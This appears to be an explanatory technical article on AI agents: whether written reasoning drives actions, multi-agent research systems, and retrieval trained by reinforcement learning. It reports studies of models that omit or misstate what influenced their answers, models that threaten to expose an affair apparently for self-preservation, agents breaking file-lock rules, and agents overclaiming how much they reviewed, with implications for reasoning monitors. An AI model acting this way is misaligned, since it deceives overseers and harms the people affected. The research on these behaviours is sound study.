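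Even with a correct table that contained every fact it needed, the model often tried to move a file that the table listed as locked. Qwen3-8B also made fewer checks, 18 instead of 155, and issued more move commands, 148 instead of 79. Its violation rate per attempt fell, but the number of violations did not. Developers therefore can't assume that an agent will act on correct facts in its context.

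### Swapping the reasoning

For the swap test, the researchers made pairs of histories that differed in one word, which stated the starting lock of one log file. Nothing later in the history mentioned that lock. Moving the file broke the rule in one version and was part of the job in the other. The model wrote reasoning for each version, and the researchers then swapped the two texts.

| History | Reasoning written for | Qwen3-8B moved the file (114 pairs) | Qwen3.5-9B moved the file (104 pairs) |
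|---|---|---|---|
| File locked | File locked | 0 | 0 |
| File locked | File unlocked | 43 | 41 |
| File unlocked | File unlocked | 45 | 41 |

Neither model ever tried to move the locked file when using its own reasoning, but with the substituted reasoning, each did so about as often as if the file had really been unlocked. In at most two pairs, changing the history but not the reasoning altered whether the agent moved the file. The agent followed the substituted reasoning even though its context contained the evidence against it.

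The result also held for Qwen3-8B when it had to account for a toggle. It tried to move the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs with substituted reasoning and in 4 with its own. The toggled version is uninformative for Qwen3.5-9B because, with its own reasoning, the model moved an unlocked file in only 12 of 303 pairs, so there were few moves that substituted reasoning could redirect.

Changing the facts inside the reasoning had far less effect than replacing all of it. When the researchers reversed only the explicit statements about whether the file was locked, the agent's choice to move the file or leave it changed in just one pair. In one example, the edited reasoning listed alpha.log as unlocked but still ended with a decision not to touch it, and the agent left it alone. In the earlier ReAct demonstration, a person removed a false statement and also added hints about what to do. The results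 here suggest that those hints may have been necessary.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found a similar dependence in another developer's model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Their agent had to cross a small grid, picking up a key to open a door on the way. The researchers took part of the reasoning from one decision and inserted it after the prompt for another, in which the model had chosen a different move. The model then gave a probability of 60 to 67% to the move that matched the inserted reasoning, and 13 to 17% to its original move.

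The experiment also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the text stated a decision, the preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. Someone who waits for the stated decision will therefore learn of the preference late, though still before the agent acts. The text could still influence the choice after the preference had settled. Even when the model gave its eventual move a probability of at least 95%, adding one sentence in favour of the runner-up changed its choice 62.5% of the time.

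### How far a thought narrows the choice

Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025), in *ReflAct*, measured the influence of thoughts without swapping them. They used entropy, which is zero when one action is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more actions. For a context c and possible actions a, it is

H = −Σ π(a | c) log π(a | c)

where π(a | c) is the probability of each action. An agent using Llama-3.1-8B played the 134 household tasks of ALFWorld, the text game from the ReAct experiments. Its mean entropy was 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 when it wrote a thought before each action. If the logarithm is the natural one, this is like going from a choice among 3.4 equally likely actions to a choice among 1.35.

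Writing a thought can narrow the agent's choice of actions without improving it. In a task that involved heating an apple, a relevant thought concentrated the probability on suitable actions, while a false thought made unsuitable actions more likely. The agent failed some tasks only when it wrote thoughts, even with the stronger GPT-4o. In one, it was looking for a bar of soap and had just put a soap bottle back in a cabinet. It then wrote a thought that led it back to the same cabinet, and it got stuck in a loop.

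Kim and colleagues changed the instructions so that the model first described its situation in relation to the goal, instead of only planning its next action. Llama's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 29% to 61%, and GPT-4o's from 85% to 93%. The models wrote before acting under both sets of instructions, so the gain came from what they wrote about.

### Explanations that leave out the cause

These experiments show that written reasoning can determine an action, but not that the reasoning includes everything that influenced the action. Other studies have found that it often doesn't. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a suggested answer in the prompt could change a model's answer without appearing in its chain-of-thought. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged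 the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

In tests of this kind, the model answers a multiple-choice question once without a hint and once with one. The hint might be that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the researchers conclude that the hint influenced it, and they check whether the model acknowledges this in its reasoning.

Young ran the test on twelve open-weight models, using hints that pointed to wrong answers. The models acknowledged the hint in 70% of the 10,276 cases in which it had changed the answer. The rate ranged from 40% to 90% between models, with no clear relation to their size. Models acknowledged 79% of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but 36% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

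DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in this study, almost twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the judge counted more kinds of statement as acknowledgement, and that the model itself may have changed. Judging the same cases another way raised the overall rate from 70% to 83%, so a single percentage is a poor measure of how faithful a model is in general. By a rough keyword count, 88% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint but only 29% of the final answers did, so people who see only the answer miss most of these acknowledgements.

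### How reasoning can both drive an action and omit its cause

A model that reads the professor's opinion doesn't have to mention it. It may recall a fact that favours B, leave out a doubt, and conclude B from what it has written. The reasoning then determines the answer, but the professor's opinion has shaped the reasoning. The swap test examines the step from reasoning to action, while the hint test examines whether the model discloses what influenced its reasoning or its answer, so a model can pass one and fail the other.

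In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this process. They collected 40 cases in which a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had followed a hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the question, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning, and had the model continue from there 100 times. The more of the original reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, so the hint had influenced many small steps instead of causing one obvious error. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often in the hinted reasoning.

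The influence can also bypass the text. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separated the two routes. Let p be the probability the model gives to the hinted answer:

Direct effect = p(hint, original reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

Indirect effect = p(no hint, hinted reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for three small models on three sets of questions, even though the researchers had tried to select reasoning that didn't mention the hint. The indirect effect was often about as large as the direct effect. The researchers also found indirect effects in a 70-billion-parameter model. However, their program for detecting mentions of the hint caught only 31% of them, so some of the selected reasoning may have mentioned it.

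Zaman and Srivastava call such reasoning incomplete rather than unfaithful. The distinction is sound, but it does little to help an overseer, who reads a plausible argument for B and sees no sign that a nudge prompted it.

The type of task also matters. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) discusses an earlier suggestion that reasoning is more faithful when it is "load-bearing", meaning that the model has to work through it in writing to reach the answer. A model can take in a professor's opinion without writing anything, but small models keep track of several toggles poorly unless they write the steps out. The written reasoning therefore had a good chance of mattering in the file-lock task.

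Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, observed both effects in one experiment with larger models. For example, they asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century and inserted into the model's reasoning a sentence about avoiding Einstein out of hatred for humans. Across 50 such questions, DeepSeek-R1 included the expected name in more than 99% of its lists without the insertion. With the insertion, DeepSeek-R1 included it in 26% and Qwen3-235B in 8%.

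When the researchers asked why the name was missing, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the inserted reason 5% of the time and Qwen3-235B 18% of the time. The models mostly gave a different, respectable reason. They admitted milder inserted reasons more often, in 35% and 71% of cases respectively. An overseer who wants to know why an agent acted should therefore read its reasoning from before the action rather than rely on asking it afterwards.

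A model's written reasoning can also include reasons that had little effect on its decision. Macar and colleagues studied a fictional scenario in which models threatened to expose a man's affair, apparently to protect themselves. Removing the sentences about self-preservation from the reasoning hardly changed what the models did, while removing the sentences in which they formed a plan had more effect.

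*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) found a similar split in poker. Agents contradicted their stated decision in less than 2% of cases, but the decision didn't always follow from the reasoning before it. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated its chance of winning at 42%, correctly wrote out a rule that required it to raise, and then decided only to call because the hand seemed marginal. When decisions departed from the reasoning, they were almost always too cautious. The stated decision or plan is thus a better guide to the next action than the reasoning before it.

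### What the file-lock experiment leaves open about larger models

Both models in the file-lock experiment are small and come from the same developer, and neither had any reason to hide what it was doing. The full history always stayed in the context, whereas in a long job the harness may compact the context and lose instructions and events. The swap tests covered single decisions, so they don't show whether an agent would notice the false reasoning a few turns later. Mouseli and Moayedi also didn't test whether a monitor reading the reasoning would catch violations.

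Larger models may depend less on written reasoning. When Mouseli and Moayedi ran the task on Qwen3 models of several sizes, reasoning lowered the violation rate by 20.5 points at 8 billion parameters and by 11.5 points at 14 billion, partly because the larger model made fewer mistakes without it. A much stronger model might track the locks without writing anything, detect that substituted reasoning conflicts with its history, and ignore that reasoning. The inserted sentences about Einstein worked on much larger models, but those questions had no correct answer that could have exposed the insertion.

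Outsiders can't determine whether the leading closed models act on their written reasoning, because a swap test requires access to the raw reasoning. Hao and colleagues left such models out for that reason. The models' providers could run the test. Whether the reasoning of stronger models will stay readable is a separate question.

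## A research system that splits a question among several agents

Anthropic's Research feature answers questions by searching the web and any sources the user has connected, such as Google Workspace. A lead agent plans the work and hands parts of it to subagents, which search at the same time and report back. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an engineering account from June 2025, describes the system's design and the mistakes its early versions made.

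In the file-lock experiment, the agent that wrote the reasoning also took the action. In the research system, the lead agent's reasoning mostly produces instructions for other agents, which see the instructions but not the reasoning.

### From the question to the answer

A research job runs as follows.

1. The lead agent reasons about the question. It considers which tools fit, how hard the question is, how many subagents to start and what each should do.
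2. It saves its plan outside the context, because the harness cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens and the plan could be lost.
3. It writes a brief for each subagent and typically starts three to five of them at once.
4. Each subagent searches on its own. After each result it reasons about the quality of what it found and what is still missing, and at the end it returns its findings.
5. The lead agent waits for the whole batch and reads the findings. If they aren't sufficient, it starts more subagents or changes its approach.
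6. Once the lead agent has enough, a separate citation agent matches the claims in the report to their sources, and the user receives the result.

The early agents misjudged how much effort a question needed, so Anthropic's engineers put rules in the prompt. Under these rules, finding a simple fact needs one agent and three to ten tool calls, a comparison might need two to four subagents with ten to fifteen calls each, and complex research might need more than ten subagents. According to Anthropic, each subagent's brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

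### Finding the board members

In one test, Anthropic asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The system that divided the job among subagents found the answer, but a single agent, which searched slowly, one step at a time, did not.

Anthropic's account doesn't include the briefs. The sector has about seventy companies, so a lead agent might give fourteen to each of five subagents. An invented brief with the four required parts could look like this:

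```
Objective:  List every current board member of the 14 companies below.
Output:     One line per person: company, full name, link to source.
Sources:    Start with each company's investor pages, then its latest
            proxy statement. Don't rely on news articles.
Boundaries: Cover only these 14 companies. Other subagents have the
            rest. If you can't confirm a board, write "not confirmed".
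```

This question is easy to divide because the subagents can look up each company's board separately, without waiting for one another. The lead agent only has to join the lists, and it can spot a gap by counting the companies in each one.

### The gain, the cost and the early failures

On Anthropic's internal research questions, a system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. This is a relative gain, and Anthropic doesn't give the two scores, so the score could have risen from 10 to 19 or from 40 to 76, for example.

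Anthropic reports that, compared with a chat, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens and a system of several agents uses about fifteen times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores. Some of the 90.2% gain therefore probably came from the extra tokens rather than from dividing the work. Anthropic largely agrees and argues that separate context windows let a system use more tokens than one agent can. Running subagents and their tool calls in parallel also cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

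Early versions started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions, or searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. Vague briefs caused other failures. When the lead agent wrote only "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Human testers also noticed that the agents preferred pages written to rank well in search engines over academic papers and personal blogs. The engineers responded with more detailed briefs, the rules on effort and guidance on choosing sources.

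A lead agent can also fail when it combines the findings. In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as lead agents on eight kinds of task. A language model graded how well each one split the task, delegated the parts and combined the results. The grades were lowest for combining results. The lead agents in this test had no tools of their own, so they couldn't look up a doubtful finding themselves.

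### Splitting a task by prompt

Researchers first got models to split tasks by changing the prompt. In least-to-most prompting (2022), the model breaks a problem into simpler questions and answers them in order, with each answer added to the prompt for the next. Decomposed prompting (also 2022) sends each part to a prompt designed for that kind of task, or to an ordinary program, and can split a part further. That method is close to the design with a lead agent and subagents. Plan-and-solve prompting (2023) needs no worked examples. It tells the model to make a plan and then carry it out, so the model skips fewer steps. Anthropic's engineers also relied mainly on prompts to improve how their agents divided the work.

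### Training a model to write the plan

A model can also learn to split tasks through reinforcement learning. But if the reward depends only on the final answer, a good plan followed by a bad search earns a low reward, which discourages the plan as well as the search. *APEX-Searcher* (Chen, Kong and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains planning and searching separately.

The planner writes two to four sub-questions before any search begins. Where a later question depends on an earlier answer, it writes a placeholder such as #1. Asked for the maternal grandfather of Antiochus X Eusebes, an ancient Syrian king, it produced this plan:

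1. Who is the mother of Antiochus X Eusebes?
2. Who is the father of #1?

The reward measures how closely the plan matches one written by a person. A program pairs the sub-questions of the two plans one to one by similarity of meaning, and keeps the pairs that score above 0.8. The reward is

R = 2M / (G + H)

where M is the number of pairs kept, G the number of sub-questions in the model's plan and H the number in the person's. If the person wrote the same two questions as the model, the reward is 4/4 = 1. Before training, the model added a needless third question about how the grandfather was related to Antiochus. If its first two questions matched, that plan would earn 4/5 = 0.8. The order of the questions doesn't affect the reward, and neither does the final answer.

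The model learned to search by imitating 14,604 examples of multi-step retrieval. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the answer key, averaged over four question sets, for two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model.

| Planning | Trained to search | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 13.4 | 27.5 |
| Untrained | No | 12.6 | 30.4 |
| Trained | No | 18.1 | 33.8 |
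| None | Yes | 23.5 | 29.1 |
| Untrained | Yes | 24.2 | 33.6 |
| Trained | Yes | 33.4 | 37.6 |

Planning without any training slightly hurt the smaller model, probably because its bad plans misdirected the searches that followed. Each model did best with both kinds of training. The larger model scored 37.6%, compared with 34.5% for StepSearch, the strongest rival with a full set of results, and 32.4% for Search-R1.

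The planner was trained on questions from a set called MuSiQue, yet on MuSiQue's test questions the larger model scored 16.4%, below StepSearch's 22.6%. Planning more like a person therefore didn't ensure the best answers, even on the kind of question used in training.

### Training a lead agent to use subagents

APEX-Searcher works through its sub-questions one at a time. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes how a model learned to run subagents in parallel. Reinforcement learning changed only the lead agent. The subagents ran on fixed earlier versions of the model, because whether the final answer is right doesn't reliably show how well each subagent did.

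The lead agent's reward had three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The first part, r_parallel, rewards starting subagents, because the lead agent otherwise tended to end up doing everything itself. A model could exploit this by starting pointless subagents, so the second part, r_finish, rewards subtasks that subagents complete. The last part, r_perf, rewards the quality of the final result. The training software gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂, the weights on the first two parts, to zero, so by the end only the quality of the result counted toward the reward.

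Moonshot also limited the number of critical steps, which measure how long a job takes when subagents work at the same time. For each stage of the job, the count is the lead agent's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If the lead agent takes one step to start three subagents, which then take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the total is 53 steps, but only 31 are critical. If the subagents split the same work into 17, 17 and 18 steps, only 19 are critical. The limit therefore encourages an even division of the work.

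With subagents, Kimi K2.5's score on BrowseComp rose from 60.6% to 78.4%. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts into a table, its score rose from 72.7% to 79.0%, and it reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. But under a limit on critical steps, a group of subagents can do more total work than one agent, so these gains may again come partly from extra computation.

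In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the subagents as well. During training, a second model read each subagent's report, the evidence behind it and the correct answer, then labelled the report helpful, neutral or harmful. A subagent with a helpful report received no penalty when the team failed, and one with a harmful report received no credit when the team succeeded.

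Before training, their model scored 59.0% on BrowseComp alone and 58.0% with subagents. Afterwards it scored 66.5% alone and 73.5% with subagents, so it had learned to benefit from them. Most of the improvement with subagents came before the reinforcement learning, when the model was trained to imitate examples and that score rose to 72.5%. Reinforcement learning for the lead agent alone, similar to Moonshot's approach, then lowered it to 70.4%.

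### The argument for a single agent

The day before Anthropic published its account, Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, published an argument against such systems, *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025). It describes a hypothetical agent that has to build a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One subagent, assigned the background, misunderstands its brief and makes scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros. Another, assigned the bird, makes one that moves nothing like the original. The lead agent then has to combine two parts that don't fit together.

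If both subagents received only the original request, they could still misread it, because its meaning may depend on earlier conversation and tool results. Even with the whole record, subagents working at the same time can't see each other's choices, so the bird and the background might still clash in style. Yan recommended a single agent that makes all the decisions, with a second model to compress its history if the job gets too long. However, compressing the history can lose instructions.

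Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, put the point about lost context mathematically. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that several agents pass on. If the agents produce M from C alone, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. An ideal single agent could write the same messages itself and then do whatever the group would have done, so it can't do worse.

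Real models aren't ideal readers, and Tran and Kiela acknowledge that several agents may do better than one when a single agent handles a long or noisy context badly. The inequality also assumes that all the information is already in C. Anthropic's subagents fetch pages that the lead agent has never read, so their reports can add information.

Tran and Kiela also compared the two approaches on questions that need several facts, giving each the same number of reasoning tokens. With 500 tokens, a single agent averaged 39.0% and the best arrangement of several agents averaged 38.0%. With 100 tokens, several agents did better, but the researchers discount this result because so few tokens allow hardly any useful reasoning.

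The two companies disagreed less about programming than the titles of their articles suggest. Anthropic wrote that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does, and that work in which all agents need the same context is a poor fit for multi-agent systems. Its research subagents only gather information, so their choices are less likely to conflict than those of two agents writing one program.

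Ten months later, Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reported that Cognition was using several agents successfully, mostly in arrangements where only one of them writes code. In one, a second agent reviews each set of code changes that Devin proposes and finds two bugs on average. The review works best when the reviewer doesn't share Devin's context, because it can then question what Devin took for granted, and because models make worse decisions as their context grows. Yan's 2025 advice to share everything therefore doesn't always hold.

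Cognition also lets a managing agent hand larger pieces of work to other agents. Yan found that the managing agents gave overly detailed instructions about code they didn't know well, and wrongly assumed the other agents had the same information they did.

### Which tasks benefit from several agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four arrangements of several agents. The study gave all five the same tools and instructions and matched budgets, and ran up to nine models on six tests. In one arrangement, a lead agent directs subagents, as in Anthropic's system. In the other three, the agents work independently, discuss the task as equals, or discuss it while a lead agent directs them. The changes below are relative to the single agent's score.

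| Task | Single agent's score | Change with a lead agent and subagents | Change with the best of the four arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −2.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −39.1% |

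The average change across all the tests and arrangements was −0.3%. Financial analysis improved because three subagents could separately study regulation and news, company filings, and the effects on operations, and the lead agent could then combine their findings. In the Minecraft test, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the materials and crafts the wall. The group gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting agent had useful work to do. Messages between the agents took up tokens that a single agent could have used for reasoning.

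The web research result suggests that tokens account for much of Anthropic's gain, because a lead agent with subagents gained almost nothing when token budgets were equal. But the models and questions were different, so this isn't a direct test of Anthropic's system. The financial result shows that splitting the work among agents can help a lot even without a larger budget.

Kim and colleagues also found that using several agents tended to lower scores on tasks where a single agent already scored above about 45%. This threshold is a loose guide, since their statistical model explained only 37% of the variation in scores on new cases. With independent agents, the rate of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Their figure that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times is an estimate of extra work based on the agents' logs.

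Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *When to Use Subagents* by representing a job as a network of dependent steps. Subagents tended to help when only a few dependencies linked otherwise separate parts of the job, but a single agent often did better when there were many. Adding more agents, or letting subagents start their own, didn't reliably help.

Newer models don't always delegate well either. *MS-Eval* (2026) tested eight of them on office work with many tools. GPT-5.6 Sol delegated the most aggressively and gained nothing from it on any measure. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) had agents build a server for running a language model and scored them by the income the server would earn per hour of processor time. When subagents were optional, neither of the two models tested started any.

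When the researchers required at least five subagent tasks, Claude Opus 5.5's income rose from $7.31 to $10.32 an hour, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from $9.70 to $2.09. GPT-6.1 Sol had given its subagents small edits and no access to the processors, so every experiment had to go through the lead agent. It completed 8 full test runs, compared with 21 when it worked alone. Each comparison is between two single runs, so chance may explain part of the difference.

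### Checking the plan, the briefs and the reports

Someone who reads the two questions about Antiochus before any search begins can see at once whether the model has confused his mother's father with his father's father. Finding that mistake in the search log would take much longer. Anthropic doesn't describe a step where the user approves the plan, but a developer could add one by having the harness hold the first subagent calls until someone has read the plan.

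The reviewer should also read the briefs, because the subagents act on them. Suppose the user wants the list of board members to find people who sit on two boards. The invented brief above covers only companies, names and links. A subagent might find ages and biographies that would distinguish two directors with the same name, but its brief doesn't tell it to report them. The lead agent can't tell whether a name that appears on two boards belongs to one person or two. Each subagent's log looks correct because the subagent followed its brief, so a reviewer can find the omission only by comparing the briefs with the user's request.

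The subagent can't make that comparison because it isn't given the user's request. For the same reason, it may not recognise a harmful job whose separate parts look harmless. A check on each subagent's actions has the same weakness unless the checker also has the request.

Once the subagents start, there are fewer chances to correct them. In the 2025 version of Anthropic's system, the lead agent couldn't redirect subagents, and the subagents couldn't coordinate. A person can't realistically follow every step of a large job either. According to the Kimi launch announcement, K2.5 can direct up to 100 subagents and make up to 1,500 tool calls. Developers can add automatic checks when an agent hands over work, as in Claude Code.

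In Wu and colleagues' system, a verifier compares each subagent's report with its brief and evidence before the lead agent receives it, and can send the subagent back to do more work. The verifier is the same model in another role, so it may miss the same things. The separate judge still labelled 9.9% of the reports harmful even after training, meaning they contained a seriously misleading claim.

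Subagents can make a review more thorough, but the final report can still mislead readers about what was missed. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes 1,200 runs in which six models reviewed collections of files, with subagents required in half the runs and prohibited in the other half. With subagents, the agents opened an average of 97.3% of the files, compared with 86.9% without them, and read more of their contents. Reports on incomplete reviews still misled readers about how much the agents had covered. Citations don't show what was missed, because they point only to material that an agent read. To find out what the agents skipped, a reader has to compare the report with the log of files they opened.

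## Search-R1, a model trained to decide when to retrieve

Anthropic's research subagents write their own search queries and decide when they have found enough. Search-R1, a method from 2025, trains a model to do this using only questions and their correct answers. It relied on vector search.

### How vector search finds a passage

An embedding model turns text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. During training it learns to give similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings, so the embeddings of "room rates in Lisbon" and "what hotels cost in Portugal's capital" are close together even though the phrases share few words. Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the documents into passages, computes an embedding for each one and stores it in a vector database. When a query arrives, the software computes the query's embedding and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest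 to it.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a query q and a passage p it is

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies their lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

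Suppose the booking agent searches the travel policy for "hotel price limit Lisbon", and the query's embedding is (3, 4). The policy has three passages, with these invented embeddings:

| Passage | Embedding | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels in Lisbon may cost up to €180 a night. | (5, 12) | (15 + 48) / (5 × 13) | 0.97 |
| Rooms at a conference venue may cost up to €220. | (4, 3) | (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) | 0.96 |
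| Exceptions need the agreement of the traveller's manager. | (12, 5) | (36 + 20) / (5 × 13) | 0.86 |

If the search returns only the two closest passages, the agent reads the €220 limit without its condition. The third passage is essential to the decision but mentions neither hotels nor Lisbon.

Real embeddings are much longer. In *Keyword search is all you need*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and colleagues (2026) used an Amazon model that produces 1,024 numbers for each passage. They cut their documents every 300 tokens, with some overlap so that fewer sentences would lose their context, though a cut can still separate a rule from its exception.

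### Fixed and agent-chosen retrieval

In fixed retrieval, the developer decides in advance when the software searches, often just once with the user's question. If that search doesn't find the needed information, the model can't search again.

In agent-chosen retrieval, the model decides during its reasoning whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) distinguishes this from fixed retrieval by whether the model or the developer controls the steps. The number of searches doesn't distinguish them, because a fixed program can also search several times in a loop.

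Searching repeatedly is slow and doesn't always help. Tang and colleagues cite measurements from a system called Adaptive-RAG, which took 0.35 seconds to answer a question directly, 3.08 seconds with one search and 27.18 seconds with several searches. On questions that needed only one search, searching several times took about nine times as long and gave slightly worse answers.

Before 2025, developers mostly got models to choose their own searches by prompting them, as in ReAct, or by training them to imitate examples. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that prompted systems adapt poorly to unfamiliar tasks because they follow workflows that people wrote in advance. Imitation needs many good examples of searching, which are hard to collect. Reinforcement learning doesn't need these examples, as long as a program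 can check whether the final answer is right.

### Four tags and a search engine

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave the model a short prompt that explains four pairs of tags, labels that mark where a stretch of text begins and ends. The model writes its reasoning between think tags, a query between search tags and its final answer between answer tags. The software puts retrieved passages between information tags.

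A run works as follows.

1. The model writes text until it closes a search tag or an answer tag.
2. If it has closed a search tag, the software extracts the query and fetches the three closest passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.
3. The software adds the passages to the context between information tags, and the model continues.
4. If the model has closed an answer tag, the run ends.

If the model neither searches nor answers, the software adds a sentence saying that the action was incorrect and the model should rethink. A cap on the number of actions keeps the run from going on forever.

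The prompt allows the model to search any number of times. Jin and colleagues left out advice on how to break up a question or write a good query because they wanted to see what the model would learn from the reward alone.

In the trace below, a trained model is asked where the company that distributed the rapper XXXTentacion's single "Revenge" is based. The reasoning and passages are shortened.

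| | Reasoning | Action | Passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the company that distributed the single | Search: XXXTentacion's single "Revenge" distributed company | *Revenge* is a mixtape released in 2017 by Empire Distribution |
| 2 | The company is Empire Distribution, so find its location | Search: Empire Distribution location | The company has its headquarters in San Francisco and offices in New York and Atlanta |
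| 3 | The company is based in San Francisco | Answer: San Francisco, California | |

Search-R1 writes each query when it needs it, and here it couldn't have written the second before it read the first passage. APEX-Searcher would have planned both questions in advance, with a placeholder for the company's name.

The answer matches the key, but the evidence for it is incomplete. The question is about a single, while the first passage is about a mixtape of the same name. The model answered as if the same company had distributed both and didn't check.

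### A reward that a program can check

During training, a program compares each of the model's answers with the answer key. The reward is 1 if the two match exactly and 0 otherwise, with no credit for good queries or sensible reasoning. Jin and colleagues chose not to train a second model as a judge because it would have added computation and complexity.

Such a simple check can mark a correct answer wrong. When asked for the title of the rock band Weezer's debut album, the model found a passage explaining that the album is self-titled and often called "The Blue Album". It correctly answered "Weezer", but the check marked this wrong because the answer key had "The Blue Album".

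Training adjusts the model to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a question, y is everything in the run that follows it, and r is the reward. The first term is the average reward the model can expect. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, where π_θ stands for the probabilities of the model in training and π_ref for those of the starting model. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge:

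D(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = Σ π_θ log(π_θ / π_ref)

Suppose the starting model would search 20% of the time at a certain point and the trained model searches 80% of the time. Using natural logarithms, the divergence for this choice is 0.8 × log 4 + 0.2 × log ¼, or about 0.83. Jin and colleagues set β to 0.001, so the penalty is less than a thousandth of the reward for a right answer. A change that reliably produces right answers therefore gains far more reward than it loses to the penalty. The penalty mainly discourages the many small changes that don't improve the answers.

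The software makes the adjustments token by token, mostly with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). A second network estimates how much reward to expect at each point. The advantage Aₜ measures how much better or worse things turned out than that estimate. Leaving out the drift penalty, PPO maximises the average over many runs of

(1 / Σ Iₜ) · Σ Iₜ · min(ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 0.8, 1.2) · Aₜ)

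where ρₜ is the new probability of token t divided by its old probability. If the advantage is positive, the model gains by making the token more likely. The clip function limits the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2, so raising the probability by more than 20% in one update brings no further gain.

The mask, Iₜ, equals 1 for tokens that the model wrote and 0 for tokens that came from the search engine. The model can still read and act on the retrieved text, but it isn't trained to write it. The passage about Empire Distribution also names several rappers signed to other labels. Without the mask, a right answer about San Francisco would train the model to write those names. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% on the researchers' tests with the mask and 34.3% without it.

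Jin and colleagues also tried an algorithm without the second network, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples several runs of the same question and compares each reward with the group's average:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

If one run in five is correct, the average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the correct run gets an advantage of 2 and each of the others gets −0.5. GRPO learned faster than PPO, but its rewards collapsed during long training. Its final scores were about one point higher than PPO's for three of the four models and eight points lower for the fourth, which was the best 7-billion-parameter model under PPO.

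### How much the training helped

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on the Natural Questions and HotpotQA question sets, then tested them on those two sets and five others. Questions in three of the seven sets mostly need one fact, and those in the other four need several. The table shows the percentage of exactly right answers, averaged over all seven sets. Where the researchers trained two versions of a model, it gives the better score.

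| Method | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering without search | 13.4 | 18.1 | 22.7 |
| One fixed search | 27.0 | 30.4 | 28.1 |
| Prompted to search when needed (Search-o1) | 25.5 | 20.6 | 31.0 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 22.9 | 27.6 | 35.7 |
| Search-R1 | 32.5 | 43.1 | 47.9 |

Jin and colleagues report improvements over a single fixed search of 41% (12.7 percentage points) for the 7-billion-parameter model and 20% (5.5 percentage points) for the smallest.

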